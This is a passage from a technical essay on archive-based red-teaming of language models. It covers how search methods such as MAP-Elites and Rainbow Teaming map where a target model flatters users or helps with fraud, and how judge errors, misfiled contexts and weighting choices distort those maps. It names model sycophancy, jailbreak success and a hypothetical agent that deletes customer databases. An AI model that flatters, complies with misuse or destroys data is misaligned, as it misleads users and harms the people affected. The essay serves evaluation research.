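MAP-Elites also preserves the error. Suppose the elite worked in 5 of its 20 tests, although its true rate is 0.10. A challenger with twice that true rate needs at least 6 successes in 20 tests to replace it, which happens only about 20% of the time. Any challenger that does replace the elite is likely to have been lucky too. ToxSearch-S has a similar problem, because Shelar and Desell define the quality of a species as the highest fitness of any member. A lucky new member can therefore raise it, but an unlucky one can't lower it.

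The simplest remedy is to test the finished archive again. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, re-evaluate each cell 512 times after the search and build a "corrected archive" from the medians, moving solutions to other cells where necessary. They then measure how much of the original score was an illusion:

QD-score loss = (QD-score − corrected QD-score) / QD-score.

If the flattery archive's score fell from 2.05 to 1.60 on retesting, the loss would be 22%. For flattery, the developer should use the mean instead of the median. Each response either is flattery or isn't, so the median would be 0 for every context that elicits flattery less than half the time. She also needs fewer tests. Sampling 512 responses for each of 100 cells would take 51,200 calls to the target, but 50 responses per cell are enough to give each rate a standard error of at most 0.07.

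Flageat and Cully compared several methods on four tasks with simulated robots. Plain MAP-Elites was consistently the worst at estimating its own scores. On three of the tasks, even a version that only tried random solutions estimated its scores better. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing slight variations of its best solutions until one scores well by luck. On one task, the random version's archive was also better after correction.

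Other methods deal with luck during the search:

| Method | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling | Tests every candidate the same number of times | Spends many tests on poor candidates |
| Adaptive sampling | Tests a challenger as often as the elite, and retests elites that face a challenge | Hard to run in parallel |
| Archive sampling | Retests the whole archive in every round | Expensive for large archives |
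| Deep-Grid | Stores several solutions per cell and lets any newcomer replace any of them | Slow to settle on the best solution |

Fixed sampling did surprisingly badly, and on two tasks it was no better than plain MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully suggest that it rejects unreliable solutions too early, when some of them could have led to better ones. It seems better to let such solutions in and reassess them later. Deep-Grid did best on three tasks, and methods that retest the archive did best on the hardest one.

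Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, propose a compromise that spends 25% of each round's evaluations on retesting. With 128 evaluations per round, the algorithm tests 96 new candidates and retests 32 solutions taken out of the archive, which then compete for a place on the basis of all their results so far. Each cell keeps up to eight solutions, so a good one can take over when an elite that scored well by luck drops out. They report that this method matched or beat the best existing one on every standard task they tried.

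A search with a budget of 15,000 prompts could follow this rule by reserving 3,750 of them for retests. The evidence for the rule comes from robotics, so it is unknown whether it would work as well on language models. The developer would still need fresh responses for the final figures, because the retests helped determine which contexts the search kept.

### Mistakes the judge keeps making

Retesting corrects for chance but not for a judge that makes the same mistake each time. If the target begins its criticism of business plans with a polite compliment, and the judge mistakes the compliment for flattery, the context will pass every retest.

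Even a judge that is rarely wrong can fill an archive with false successes. If it marks 1% of honest responses as flattery, and the search tests 100 candidates in a cell where the target never flatters, the probability of at least one false success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

On a grid of nine such cells, the developer would see successes in five or six. If the developer checked the judge on randomly chosen responses, they would correctly find that it is 99% accurate on honest ones, but they would learn little about its accuracy on the responses that the search selected.

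Mitra manually checked 50 random responses and found no refusals counted as compliance, but a sample this small could miss an error rate high enough to distort the map. If 5% of all responses were false successes, a sample of 50 would still contain none about 8% of the time. Even a lower rate could affect many cells, because the search tried up to 900 prompts per model and filled 36 cells, or about 25 prompts per filled cell. At a false-positive rate of 2%, about 40% of cells with no real success would show a false one.

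The best measurements come from people who rate the archive itself. Experts who checked Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity archives rejected between 6% and 20% of the successes. The JailbreakBench experiment gives a less direct measurement, using two automatic judges. Llama Guard flagged 66 of Samvelyan and colleagues' 1,000 prompts as producing a harmful response in at least one of four tries, and these covered 41 behaviours. JailbreakBench's own classifier flagged 8 prompts, covering 7 behaviours. If the stricter classifier is right, at least 58 of the 66 successes (88%) are false.

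The search may not have caused this disagreement. For PAIR with the same mutator, Llama Guard counted 14 successes and the other classifier counted one, so Llama Guard may have a lower threshold for calling a response harmful. A developer could separate the two explanations by having both judges score a random sample of candidates as well as the elites. If the judges disagree much more often about the elites, the search has probably selected for one judge's errors.

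Requiring two judges to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 1% of honest responses and their errors are independent, both accept 0.01%, and the chance of a false success among 100 candidates falls from 63% to about 1%. But if both misread polite compliments, the second judge will catch few of those errors. Munshi and colleagues, who used two judges from different companies, acknowledge that people still need to check their judges for bias.

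People should label a sample of the elites. If they reject 8 out of 50, the estimated share of false successes is 16%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 29%. That estimate is precise enough to show whether the map is broadly right, but not whether one cell differs from its neighbour.

### Contexts in the wrong cell

An error in the descriptor can hide the very difference a map is supposed to show. Suppose the target flatters neutral users about their poems 60% of the time but boastful users at most 20%. A classifier files contexts by type of user, and mistakes 5% of neutral users for boastful ones. After 40 messages from neutral users, the probability that at least one has landed in the boastful cell is

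1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

That message scores 0.60, so no message from a genuinely boastful user can replace it. The map shows the same rate for both kinds of user. Flageat and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in robots. If a sensor wrongly reports that a robot is walking on three of its four legs, that robot will be faster than any that really uses three and will replace them in the archive.

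When descriptors are noisy, MAP-Elites favours solutions that are hard to classify, because they can land in several cells and so survive more easily. Flageat and Cully cite earlier work that found this bias. For example, a message from a user who sounds both nervous and boastful might land in two cells.

Grids can also be finer than the measurement allows. The cells in Munshi and colleagues' maps are 0.04 wide on each axis. If the model that scores the prompts had a typical error of 0.05, a prompt from the middle of a cell would land in the correct row 31% of the time and in the correct cell about 10% of the time. Scoring a few hundred prompts twice would show how large the error is, and the cells should be at least that wide.

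Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before generating an attack and relies on the mutator to follow its instructions, whereas QDRT classifies each attack after generating it. *EliteReplay* (2026), which collects different solutions to reasoning problems, requests one approach but files each solution under the approach that solution actually uses.

A developer can also combine the two methods by requesting a cell and then keeping the context only if a classifier also assigns it to that cell. Suppose the mutator produces a context in the requested cell 80% of the time, and the classifier confirms 90% of the correct contexts and 5% of the wrong ones. The search keeps 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73% of candidates, and 0.01/0.73 = 1.4% of those are in the wrong cell, compared with 20% without the check. The share among the elites could be higher, because a misfiled context with high fitness tends to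 become its cell's elite.

When Wang and colleagues relabelled the attack styles with a second model, QDRT's QD-score fell by 2% to 10%, depending on the target. GFlowNets' score fell by 4% to 11%, so QDRT had apparently not exploited the first classifier more than GFlowNets had. But the QD-score could stay the same even if many attacks changed cells, because it is a sum over cells and swapping two attacks doesn't change the sum. The share of attacks that kept their label would be a better test of the map.

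Some contexts belong in more than one cell because the categories overlap. Tava gives each attack only one label, even if it combines several techniques, and Samvelyan and colleagues note that Rainbow Teaming's categories are not mutually exclusive. A better classifier can't fix overlapping categories, but the developer could ask two people to classify the same 50 contexts, then merge or redefine any categories they often confuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of styles could change the QD-scores, and leave a systematic test to later work.

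### Measuring diversity

Even if every context is in the right cell, the archive may contain less variety than the number of filled cells suggests. Researchers use several measures to check:

- **Self-BLEU** compares each text with all the others in the set and averages the results. BLEU measures how many of a text's short word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in the comparison texts.
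- **Mean pairwise embedding distance** is the average of 1 − cos(u, v) over all pairs of texts, where cos(u, v) is the similarity of their embeddings.
- **Category entropy**, normalised as in Toh and colleagues' evenness index, is 0 if all the texts are in one category and 1 if they are spread evenly over the categories.
- **The Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in a 2022 paper of the same name, estimates the effective number of different texts.

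To calculate the Vendi score, put the similarity of every pair of texts in a table, with 1 for the similarity of each text with itself, and divide the table by the number of texts n. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of this matrix add up to 1, and the score is

V = exp(−λ₁ ln λ₁ − … − λₙ ln λₙ).

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if they have nothing in common.

These measures can contradict each other. Here are two sets of three messages:

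| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| I'm scared to share this poem. Is it good? | Is my poem good? I am very nervous. |
| Reading my verses aloud terrifies me. Do they work? | Is my poem good? I am very talented. |
| My hands shake whenever anyone sees what I write. Any thoughts? | Is my poem good? I am merely curious. |

Set A has three paraphrases of one approach, a nervous poet. Set B has three kinds of user (nervous, boastful and neutral) but almost the same wording. As a simple stand-in for self-BLEU, the next table counts how many two-word sequences in each message also occur in another message of the same set. The embedding similarities, 0.8 for each pair in set A and 0.9 for each pair in set B, are invented.

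| Measure | Set A | Set B | More varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated two-word sequences | 0% | 81% | A |
| Mean pairwise embedding distance | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| Vendi score, using embeddings | 1.6 | 1.3 | A |
| Entropy across kinds of user | 0 | 1 | B |
| Vendi score, using kinds of user | 1.0 | 3.0 | B |

For the last row, two messages have a similarity of 1 if they come from the same kind of user and 0 otherwise. Which set has the higher Vendi score therefore depends on how the developer defines similarity. If she sorted the messages by topic instead, both sets would have an entropy of zero, because all six messages are about poems.

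The choice of measure also affects how large a difference in variety looks. Removing Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter raised self-BLEU by 88%, but BERTScore, which compares texts by the embeddings of their words, rose by only 12%, from 0.74 to 0.83. The compression ratio, or how much a standard program can shrink the archive by exploiting repetition, roughly doubled. All three increases indicate a loss of variety, but a developer who looked only at BERTScore might think the loss was minor.

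An average distance also doesn't show how many kinds of context there are. If a large archive is evenly divided into ten tight clusters, each 0.40 from every other, 90% of pairs come from different clusters, and the average distance is about 0.36. Two equal clusters 0.72 apart give the same average. *QD-Rec* (2026), which uses an archive to produce varied recommendations, found that diversity measured by embeddings changed little after about 100 evaluations, while the archive kept growing. It suggests this was probably because the new entries were distinct ideas within the region the archive already spanned.

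Counting near-duplicates has a similar weakness, because the count depends on the similarity cut-off. In Tava's experiments, 13% to 21% of pairs of attacks on the same request had a similarity above 0.95 at the end of training. Tava points out that paraphrases built on the same template can fall below this cut-off, so the number of templates remains unknown.

Text length also affects measured variety. Before any training, the average distance between Tava's attacks was 0.24 to 0.26 among the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 among the longest third. An attacker could therefore seem to lose about a fifth of its variety just by writing longer messages. Longer texts can also raise self-BLEU, because they contain more sequences for other texts to match. A larger archive can raise it too, so self-BLEU is comparable only between sets of similar size.

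### Cells without a success

If no context in a cell elicits the behaviour, the search may never have tried the cell, it may have tried and missed a context that works, or the target may really be safe there. An archive that stores only elites often doesn't contain enough information to distinguish these cases. Some methods also discard weak contexts, so a cell that the search tried hundreds of times can look the same as one it never reached.

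Samvelyan and colleagues partly distinguish unexplored areas from safe ones in their map of trivia questions, which uses separate colours for vacant cells, unsuccessful attempts and successful questions. Munshi and colleagues use white for safe areas on their heatmaps but for unexplored areas on their maps of vulnerable regions, and they describe part of the map of GPT-OSS-20B as "largely unexplored or safe".

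The distinction between an empty cell and a harmless one matters for their claim that none of the five additional models failed in 296 of the 625 cells. An average run on Llama 4 Maverick filled about 152 cells, of which 128 were vulnerable, so only about 24 held a response that was not a failure. If the claim is based on typical single runs, at most about 24 of the 296 cells can have a harmless result for all five models. The rest are empty for at least one model.

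The number of attempts shows how much a failed search can rule out. If a share p of the attacker's attempts in a cell would work, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

If 20 attempts in a cell all fail, the true success rate there could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures, that limit falls to 1%. Munshi and colleagues used 3,000 queries for each of the five models, or about five per cell if the search had spread them evenly. Five failures in a row only rule out success rates above 45%.

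This limit applies to the average attempt, not to the best possible context. Suppose one in every hundred contexts that the attacker writes for a cell works 90% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is then 0.9%, and there is a 7% chance that 300 attempts all fail. No finite search can show that a cell contains no effective context, but a map can show how many attempts failed if the search records every attempt and not only the elites.

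### How many kinds of success are still missing?

Looking at cells one by one doesn't show how many kinds of success lie outside the grid or remain undiscovered within it. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species their samples have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a partial answer. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied methods for counting species to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input is a sample, and each part of the program it reaches can count as a species.

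For eliciting contexts, the samples are successes and the species are families, meaning groups of contexts that use the same approach. Suppose the developer has 200 successes, and 12 of the families contain only one success each. The estimated probability that the next success will belong to a new family is

(families seen once) / (all successes) = 12/200 = 6%.

If we remove one of the 200 successes at random, its family will be missing from the other 199 only if that success was the family's sole member, which is true for 12 of the 200. Treating the removed success as the next one to be found, we estimate that the next success has about a 6% chance of belonging to a new family.

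At 6%, the developer can expect a new family after about 17 more successes. The estimate doesn't show how many families are missing, since the 6% could be one fairly common family or sixty very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how she defines a family. If she divided the same successes more finely and 40 families had only one member, it would be 20%.

The calculation assumes that future successes come from the same distribution as past ones. An archive search breaks this assumption because it builds new contexts from old ones and keeps changing which cells it aims for. The developer can avoid this problem by freezing the attacker at the end of the search and collecting a new batch of independent contexts for the estimate.

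A more serious problem is that the estimate describes the attacker as much as the target. Consider an attacker that has collapsed to writing as a nervous user 99.9% of the time. As before, nervous users elicit flattery in 80% of attempts and boastful users in 60%. The share of its successes that come from boastful users is

(0.001 × 0.6) / (0.999 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 0.6) ≈ 0.08%.

There is an 86% chance that 200 successes include no boastful user. If all 200 belong to the nervous family, no family appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success comes from a new family is zero. A map can therefore look more complete as an attacker narrows its search. The estimate is nearly correct for this attacker's next success, but an attacker that used both styles equally would get 43% of its successes from boastful users.

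Tava's results show how this could happen. Its attackers had succeeded with claims of authority earlier in training, but such claims accounted for at most two of the 5,616 successes in the last three updates. A random sample of 200 of those successes would have at most a 7% chance of including any such claim.

A second attacker that searches differently provides a direct check. Suppose the first attacker's estimate is 1%, but 30 of the second attacker's 200 successes belong to families the first never found. Then the first map is missing 15% of the second attacker's successes, and the 1% estimate applied only to what the first attacker would find next.

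## Does a mapped region say more about a disposition than a maximum does?

Once the developer has retested every elite, checked the judge and confirmed that each context is in the right cell, she knows how often those contexts elicit flattery. Whether she also knows how strongly the target is disposed to flatter depends on what a disposition is. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and some of the problems they raised also arise when someone tries to summarise a map in one number.

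### What it is to have a disposition

A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) treats this as the puzzling feature of dispositions, because two objects can differ in what they are disposed to do without ever having behaved differently. Philosophers usually describe a disposition by a stimulus, such as a blow to the glass, and a manifestation, such as breaking. For the target, the stimulus could be a user sharing some work and asking for an opinion, and the manifestation would be flattery.

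The most obvious definition is the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if x would do M if C occurred.

David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits C. B. Martin with refuting this analysis. Martin imagined a live electrical wire attached to a device that makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it, so the wire is live but would not conduct if touched. A chat product could similarly switch to a stricter model whenever a user shares a poem. In another counterexample, packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking, which philosophers call masking the fragility. A system prompt requiring blunt criticism could mask a disposition to flatter.

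The analysis can also fail when the disposition is absent. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if you struck it near someone who hates the sound and tears up any dish that makes it. Similarly, an app that adds a compliment to every response would make an honest model look like a flatterer.

One reply is to make the condition more specific. The packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing. A developer can likewise state which system prompt and filters were in place during the search. Changing the system prompt can make a large difference to the results, as Rainbow Teaming showed.

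### From one condition to many cases

Making the conditions more specific doesn't explain how dispositions can come in degrees. One glass can be more fragile than another even if "it would break if someone struck it" is true of both. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) list this among five further problems for conditional analyses, along with the problem of Achilles' heels. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, retells their example of a very sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one corner, at just the right angle and with exactly the right force. If the chosen condition described that fall, the block would count as fragile.

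Manley and Wasserman's alternative considers many cases at once:

x is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if x would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases.

A C-case is one specific way for the condition to occur, such as a fall from a certain height at a certain angle. The block breaks in very few of these cases and the glass in most. The proportion also measures the disposition's strength, because the proposal counts an object as more fragile if it breaks in a larger proportion of cases. A suitable proportion can be less than half. In one example, Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening, although he would do so on only about a third of evenings.

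A worst-case search would find a fall that breaks the block and another that breaks the glass. Distinguishing the block from the glass would require testing many different falls. On this account, a map comes closer to measuring a disposition than a maximum does.

Counting is harder when the outcome depends on chance. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. The object is plainly fragile, but no kind of fall counts towards its fragility, because there is none in which it strictly *would* break. The same problem arises with language models, which sometimes give honest criticism even in a context with an elicitation rate of 0.95.

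One way out is to count the cases in which the manifestation is likely, as a map does when it counts cells above a threshold. Vetter objects that this requires two cut-offs, one for the probability and one for the proportion. It also replaces a disposition to break with a disposition to have a high chance of breaking. She prefers to define cases so precisely that each has only one outcome, which for a language model would mean counting responses instead of contexts. According to Friend and Kimpton-Nye, in *Dispositions and Powers*, Manley and Wasserman prefer to weight cases by the probability of the manifestation. Applied to a language model, both approaches suggest an average:

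strength = Σ w(x) r(x),

where r(x) is the elicitation rate of context x, and w(x) is the weight that the context receives. The weights add up to 1.

### Objections to counting cases

The formula doesn't specify where the weights come from. A glass can be dropped in infinitely many ways, and the falls that break it and the falls that don't may form infinite sets of the same size, so it is unclear what proportion of falls break it. Contexts are finite in number, because every model has a maximum input length, but weighting them all equally would put nearly all the weight on very long gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 100,000 times as many texts of 101 tokens as of 100.

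Vetter also finds the word "suitable" too elastic. A typical fragile glass might break in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but in less than 1% of all situations, since it is usually safe in a cupboard. Flattery has the same ambiguity. If 2% of a target's conversations contain a request for feedback, and the target flatters in 30% of those and never elsewhere, it flatters in 0.6% of all conversations. Vetter tentatively proposes leaving out the stimulus and using the rate across all situations for every disposition. A developer would do better to report both rates, because one measures how often the target flatters when asked for feedback and the other measures how often it flatters overall.

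Friend and Kimpton-Nye worry that the result depends on which cases happen to be included. If the law required a protective case around every Ming vase, those vases might break less often than kitchen tumblers, even though they are more fragile. Similarly, a target could seem less disposed to flatter than it is if it rarely flatters in practice only because most people use it to write code. Friend and Kimpton-Nye accept that a wide enough range of cases may avoid this problem.

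They consider malleability a harder case. Any pressure deforms an object a little, so counting the cases in which it deforms can't show that one metal is twice as malleable as another. Flattery also varies in degree. Two targets may both flatter in 30% of responses, even if one calls a weak poem promising and the other calls it a masterpiece. To distinguish them, the developer needs a judge that scores how strong the flattery is.

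In a rival account that Friend and Kimpton-Nye discuss, Aimar measures fragility by how easily an object breaks, for example by how little stress it takes. The equivalent for flattery would be how little a user has to do to get it. A map could include this with an axis for pressure, from a neutral request to repeated pleas for reassurance.

### Patterns instead of averages

An average also doesn't show how the behaviour changes with the situation. Friend and Kimpton-Nye argue that an account of many dispositions has to connect each degree of the stimulus with a degree of the manifestation. Their example is oobleck, a mixture of cornstarch and water. It can break under a weak stress, but over some range it breaks less easily as the stress increases, whereas fragile objects break more easily. An oobleck sample and a fragile object could therefore break in the same proportion of cases even though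 they respond to increasing stress in opposite ways.

Personality psychologists had a similar problem. They usually averaged a person's behaviour across situations and treated the differences between situations as noise. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, tried to explain how personality can be stable when behaviour varies so much. In their theory, the variation follows a predictable pattern that differs from person to person. Psychologists call this pattern an if-then profile. For example, a person might argue if a colleague criticises her but go quiet if her manager does.

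Suppose one target flatters nervous users 60% of the time and never flatters boastful users, while another does the reverse. If both kinds of user are equally common, each target flatters 30% of the time, even though their profiles are opposite. A grid with the user's manner as an axis records this difference. Mischel and Shoda explain such profiles in humans by differences in how readily beliefs, feelings and goals come into play and how they interact. A developer can use if-then profiles without assuming that a language model works the same way.

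### The case for the map

A map can show whether a failure is isolated or widespread. Munshi and colleagues interpret a high maximum as a single brittle weakness if few cells are vulnerable, and as a sign that the model fails in many independent ways if many are. "Independent" may be too strong, because one framing can work in many cells, as in Rainbow Teaming's unfiltered archive. Munshi and colleagues recommend maps for repairing particular weaknesses, comparing models and checking whether a new version is worse.

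A map can also show which features matter, and this makes it possible to predict what will happen in untested contexts. The rates in this example are invented:

| | Neutral user | Nervous user |
|---|---|---|
| Poem | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Business plan | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Maths proof | 0.15 | not tested |

Nervousness raises the rate by 0.60 for both poems and business plans, while switching between those topics changes it by only 0.10. If the pattern also holds for proofs, the missing rate should be about 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.75. A developer who knew only the maximum, 0.80, would have no reason to expect nervousness to matter for proofs.

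The table needs typical rates for each cell, but an ordinary archive holds elites, which are maxima within their cells. Suppose the best message from a nervous poet mentions a dying grandmother and has a rate of 0.80, while most nervous poets' messages have rates of about 0.30. Much of the apparent effect of nervousness would then come from the grandmother. To avoid this, the developer could collect 20 ordinary messages for each cell after the search and average their rates. The elites would still show how bad each cell can get.

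### The case for the maximum

Someone who knows about the concrete block's weak corner can break it, however many other falls it survives. An adversary can likewise look for the target's weak spots, share them online and use them repeatedly. If the developer only wants to know whether such a person could get the target to help with fraud, one reliable context is enough to show that they could, even if the target refuses in 99% of the other cells.

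Some behaviours are also serious enough that even a tiny rate matters. Suppose an AI agent that manages company records deletes a customer's database once in every 100,000 tasks, or about ten times in a million. A map based on 20 responses per context would almost certainly show a rate of zero everywhere. A worst-case search might find the unusual instructions that make deletion common enough to notice, study and prevent.

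This argument supports searching for severe failures, but the highest elicitation rate is a poor measure of how much harm to expect. If the instructions that produce that rate almost never occur in practice, most of the ten deletions probably have another cause, and fixing the model's behaviour in that one context might barely change their number.

### Two models and ten cells

Which of two models looks worse can depend on the measure. Suppose a grid has ten cells, one for each kind of work a user might share. Model A flatters 90% of the time when the work is a business plan and never otherwise. Model B flatters 30% of the time for every kind of work.

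| Measure | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate in any cell | 0.90 | 0.30 | A |
| Share of cells with a rate above 0.5 | 10% | 0% | A |
| Average over the ten cells | 0.09 | 0.30 | B |
| Average if half of all users share business plans | 0.45 | 0.30 | A |
| Average over cells after splitting business plans into six | 0.36 | 0.30 | A |

Counting cells above a threshold gives model B a score of zero, even though it flatters in almost a third of conversations. This is a practical version of Vetter's objection to counting only cases in which the manifestation is likely.

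Model A's average over the ten cells is 0.9/10 = 0.09. If half of all users share business plans, its average weighted by use is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Model B's average is 0.30 under any weights because it behaves the same way in every cell. Model A is worse whenever business plans make up more than a third of use, since 0.9/3 = 0.30.

For the last row, the developer replaces the cell for business plans with six cells for types of business, such as restaurants, shops and software companies. The grid now has 15 cells, and model A's average is 6 × 0.9/15 = 0.36. Neither model has changed, and nobody has learned anything new about them. Splitting the cell into five would have been enough to reverse the models' order.

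The size of a weak region therefore depends on how much weight each context is given. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it makes the average depend on how finely the developer divides the contexts. Weighting by use avoids this. If business plans make up half of use, their six cells share half the weight, and model A's average stays at 0.45 even if the developer divides them further.

### Whose contexts should count?

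At least three kinds of weight are reasonable:

| Weights | What they assume | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Every cell matters equally | Looking for weaknesses in neglected areas | The result changes when someone redraws the cells |
| Deployment | Contexts matter in proportion to how often they occur in use | Predicting how often the behaviour will occur | Rare contexts almost disappear |
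| Adversary | Contexts matter in proportion to how likely an attacker is to try them | Estimating the risk of deliberate misuse | Attackers differ, and they adapt after each repair |

Deployment weights give the expected frequency of flattery, which may differ from the strength of the disposition. If people stopped sharing business plans with model A, its deployment average would fall to zero even though the model had not changed, just as a Ming vase stays fragile when it is protected. The developer should report the rate of 0.90 for that condition if she wants to describe how strongly model A is disposed to flatter about business plans. Estimating how much flattery users will encounter also requires knowing how often the condition arises.

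The maximum gives all the adversary weight to the context with the highest rate. This suits an attacker who already knows the best context, but not every attacker. Suppose each model's rates for help with fraud match its earlier rates for flattery, and each cell is now a way of asking. An attacker who knows the best cell succeeds on the first attempt 90% of the time with model A and 30% of the time with model B.

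If the attacker knows nothing about the models and tries each of the ten ways once, the chance of at least one success is 90% for model A, where only one attempt can work. For model B it is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Model B is now riskier. Repeated attempts also reduce model A's disadvantage against an informed attacker, who needs two attempts to have a 99% chance of success on model A and 13 on model B. The maximum matters most if attackers share what they find and the provider blocks them after a failed attempt. If they can retry freely, a moderate success rate in almost every context may be just as dangerous. These figures assume that each attempt is independent.

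### Finding a failure or estimating its probability

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars already separate questions of this kind. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review methods that test a system in simulation without examining its internal workings. Let p(x) be the probability that situation x occurs in real use. They distinguish three aims:

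1. Falsification finds any x in which the system fails.
2. Most-likely failure analysis finds the x with the highest p(x) among those in which the system fails.
3. Failure probability estimation calculates the probability that a situation drawn from p leads to a failure.

A language model can fail in a context on one attempt and not on the next, so each context x has a failure rate r(x). If p(x) is the probability of that context in deployment, the overall failure probability is the weighted average Σ p(x) r(x). A failure in deployment is most likely to come from the context with the highest p(x) r(x).

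The most likely failure can be very different from the worst one. Suppose one message in a million comes from a user with a poem for a dying grandmother, and the target flatters 95% of these users. One in a hundred comes from a user asking about a CV, and the target flatters 20% of them. The CV messages lead to about 2,100 times as many flattering responses as the poem messages, but a worst-case search would return the poem.

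Worst-case search is a form of falsification, and an archive search attempts falsification in every cell. Neither uses p(x), so neither can identify the most likely failure or estimate how often failures happen. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, and recommends estimating the distribution of failures for a more complete assessment. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that the process of estimating the failure probability can also find failures and show which are most likely.

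If failures are rare, testing random situations from real use wastes most of the tests. Importance sampling deals with this by drawing situations from another distribution, q, that produces more failures, and then correcting for the difference. With N tests, the estimate is

P = (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) × (1 if test i fails, otherwise 0).

Suppose nervous users send 2% of real messages, but the developer uses them for 80 of her 200 tests (40%). The target flatters in 64 of those 80 tests and in 6 of the 120 others. Flattery therefore occurs in 35% of the tests. Each flattered nervous user counts as 0.02/0.40 = 0.05, and each of the others counts as 0.98/0.60 ≈ 1.63. The estimate for real use is

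(64 × 0.05 + 6 × 1.63)/200 ≈ 0.065.

So the target flatters in about 6.5% of real messages, less than a fifth of the share in the tests.

The method works only if q gives some probability to every situation that can cause a failure in real use. An attacker that has narrowed to a few styles barely meets this condition. If it writes as a boastful user 0.1% of the time, but half of real users are boastful, each boastful message has a weight of 500. A sample of 200 messages has an 82% chance of including none, and then the estimate leaves out half of real use. If one appears and elicits flattery, it adds 500/200 = 2.5 to a probability that can't exceed 1. Corso and colleagues describe large weights as a sign that q is a poor choice. The remedies they review include limiting the weights and combining the estimate with ordinary random tests.

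Prompts from an archive don't fit this formula, because each one depends on earlier results and nobody knows how likely the search was to produce it. A developer with access to real conversations could draw a sample for each cell, measure the average rate and multiply it by the cell's share of use. Outside researchers usually don't have those conversations and would have to assume a range of weights. If model A looked worse than model B under all of them, the ranking wouldn't depend on the exact weights.

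When no probability model is available, Corso and colleagues suggest measuring how well the tests fill the space of situations. One measure compares the share of tests in each region with the region's share of the total volume. Another uses the distance from each point on a grid to the nearest test, so it depends on how fine the grid is. Both are natural for speeds and distances, but contexts have no obvious volume. The distance between two poems depends on the descriptor or embedding the researcher chooses, so these measures don't solve the weighting problem either.

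### How to test whether a map measures a disposition

If a map measures a disposition, it should predict what the target does in contexts that the search never tried. To test this, the developer can set aside some cells, predict their rates from the rest, and then measure them. For nervous users with maths proofs, the pattern in the earlier table gave a prediction of 0.75, while the average of the five measured rates is 0.39. If new messages elicit flattery at a rate of 0.70, the prediction from the pattern is off by 0.05 and the average is off by 0.31. If the measured rate is 0.20, nervousness doesn't have the same effect on every topic. The comparison needs many cells because a single cell is weak evidence.

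The new contexts should also come from a different source, such as other attackers or real users. Held-out attacks from the original search can be misleading. Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained model resisted nearly all of them, but a new search still succeeded 39% of the time.

Munshi and colleagues describe their maps as learnable, continuous structures. They don't report a test on held-out contexts, but they could run one by hiding a fifth of the filled cells and predicting their scores from neighbouring cells. The predictions would have to be more accurate than guessing the map's average score for every hidden cell. That average would be hard to beat for Llama-3-8B, because most of its cells have nearly the same high score. GPT-OSS-20B's map is more varied, so testing it would be more informative.

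A second test is whether independent searches of the same target produce the same map. Some evidence comes from Munshi and colleagues, who ran three searches on each of their five additional models. For Llama 4 Maverick, coverage averaged 24.3%, with a standard deviation of 15.0 percentage points. Given those figures, the runs could agree most if two covered 15.6% of the grid and the third covered 41.6%. Even if the larger archive then contained every cell of a smaller one, the two would share only 15.6/41.6 = 38% of the cells that either filled.

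Munshi and colleagues report overlaps of 48% to 69% between different models, calculated in the same way. Llama 4 Maverick's archive overlapped with those of the four other models by 54% to 69%. If these figures come from single runs, two searches of Llama 4 Maverick could differ more from each other than from a search of another model. If they come from pooled runs, the pooling would hide the disagreement between runs. The overlap between runs on the same model would settle the question, but Munshi and colleagues don't report it. The small budget of 3,000 queries may explain part of the disagreement, and longer searches might agree better.

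The totals for Claude Haiku 4.5 were far more stable, but two searches can find the same number of vulnerable cells in different places. Anyone who wants to use maps to check whether a new version is safer, as Munshi and colleagues recommend, first needs to know how much two maps of the same version differ. The repeat searches should also use different attackers and starting prompts, so that the maps don't agree just because the searches were run the same way.

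The map's main conclusions should also hold when the grid changes. The developer can re-sort the same contexts using shifted boundaries, larger cells or different features, and check whether the same model still looks worse and the same features still matter. She needs a record of every context the search tried, because one that was outscored in its old cell might score highest in a new one. The ranking of models A and B by their cell averages fails this test, because dividing business plans into six reverses it.

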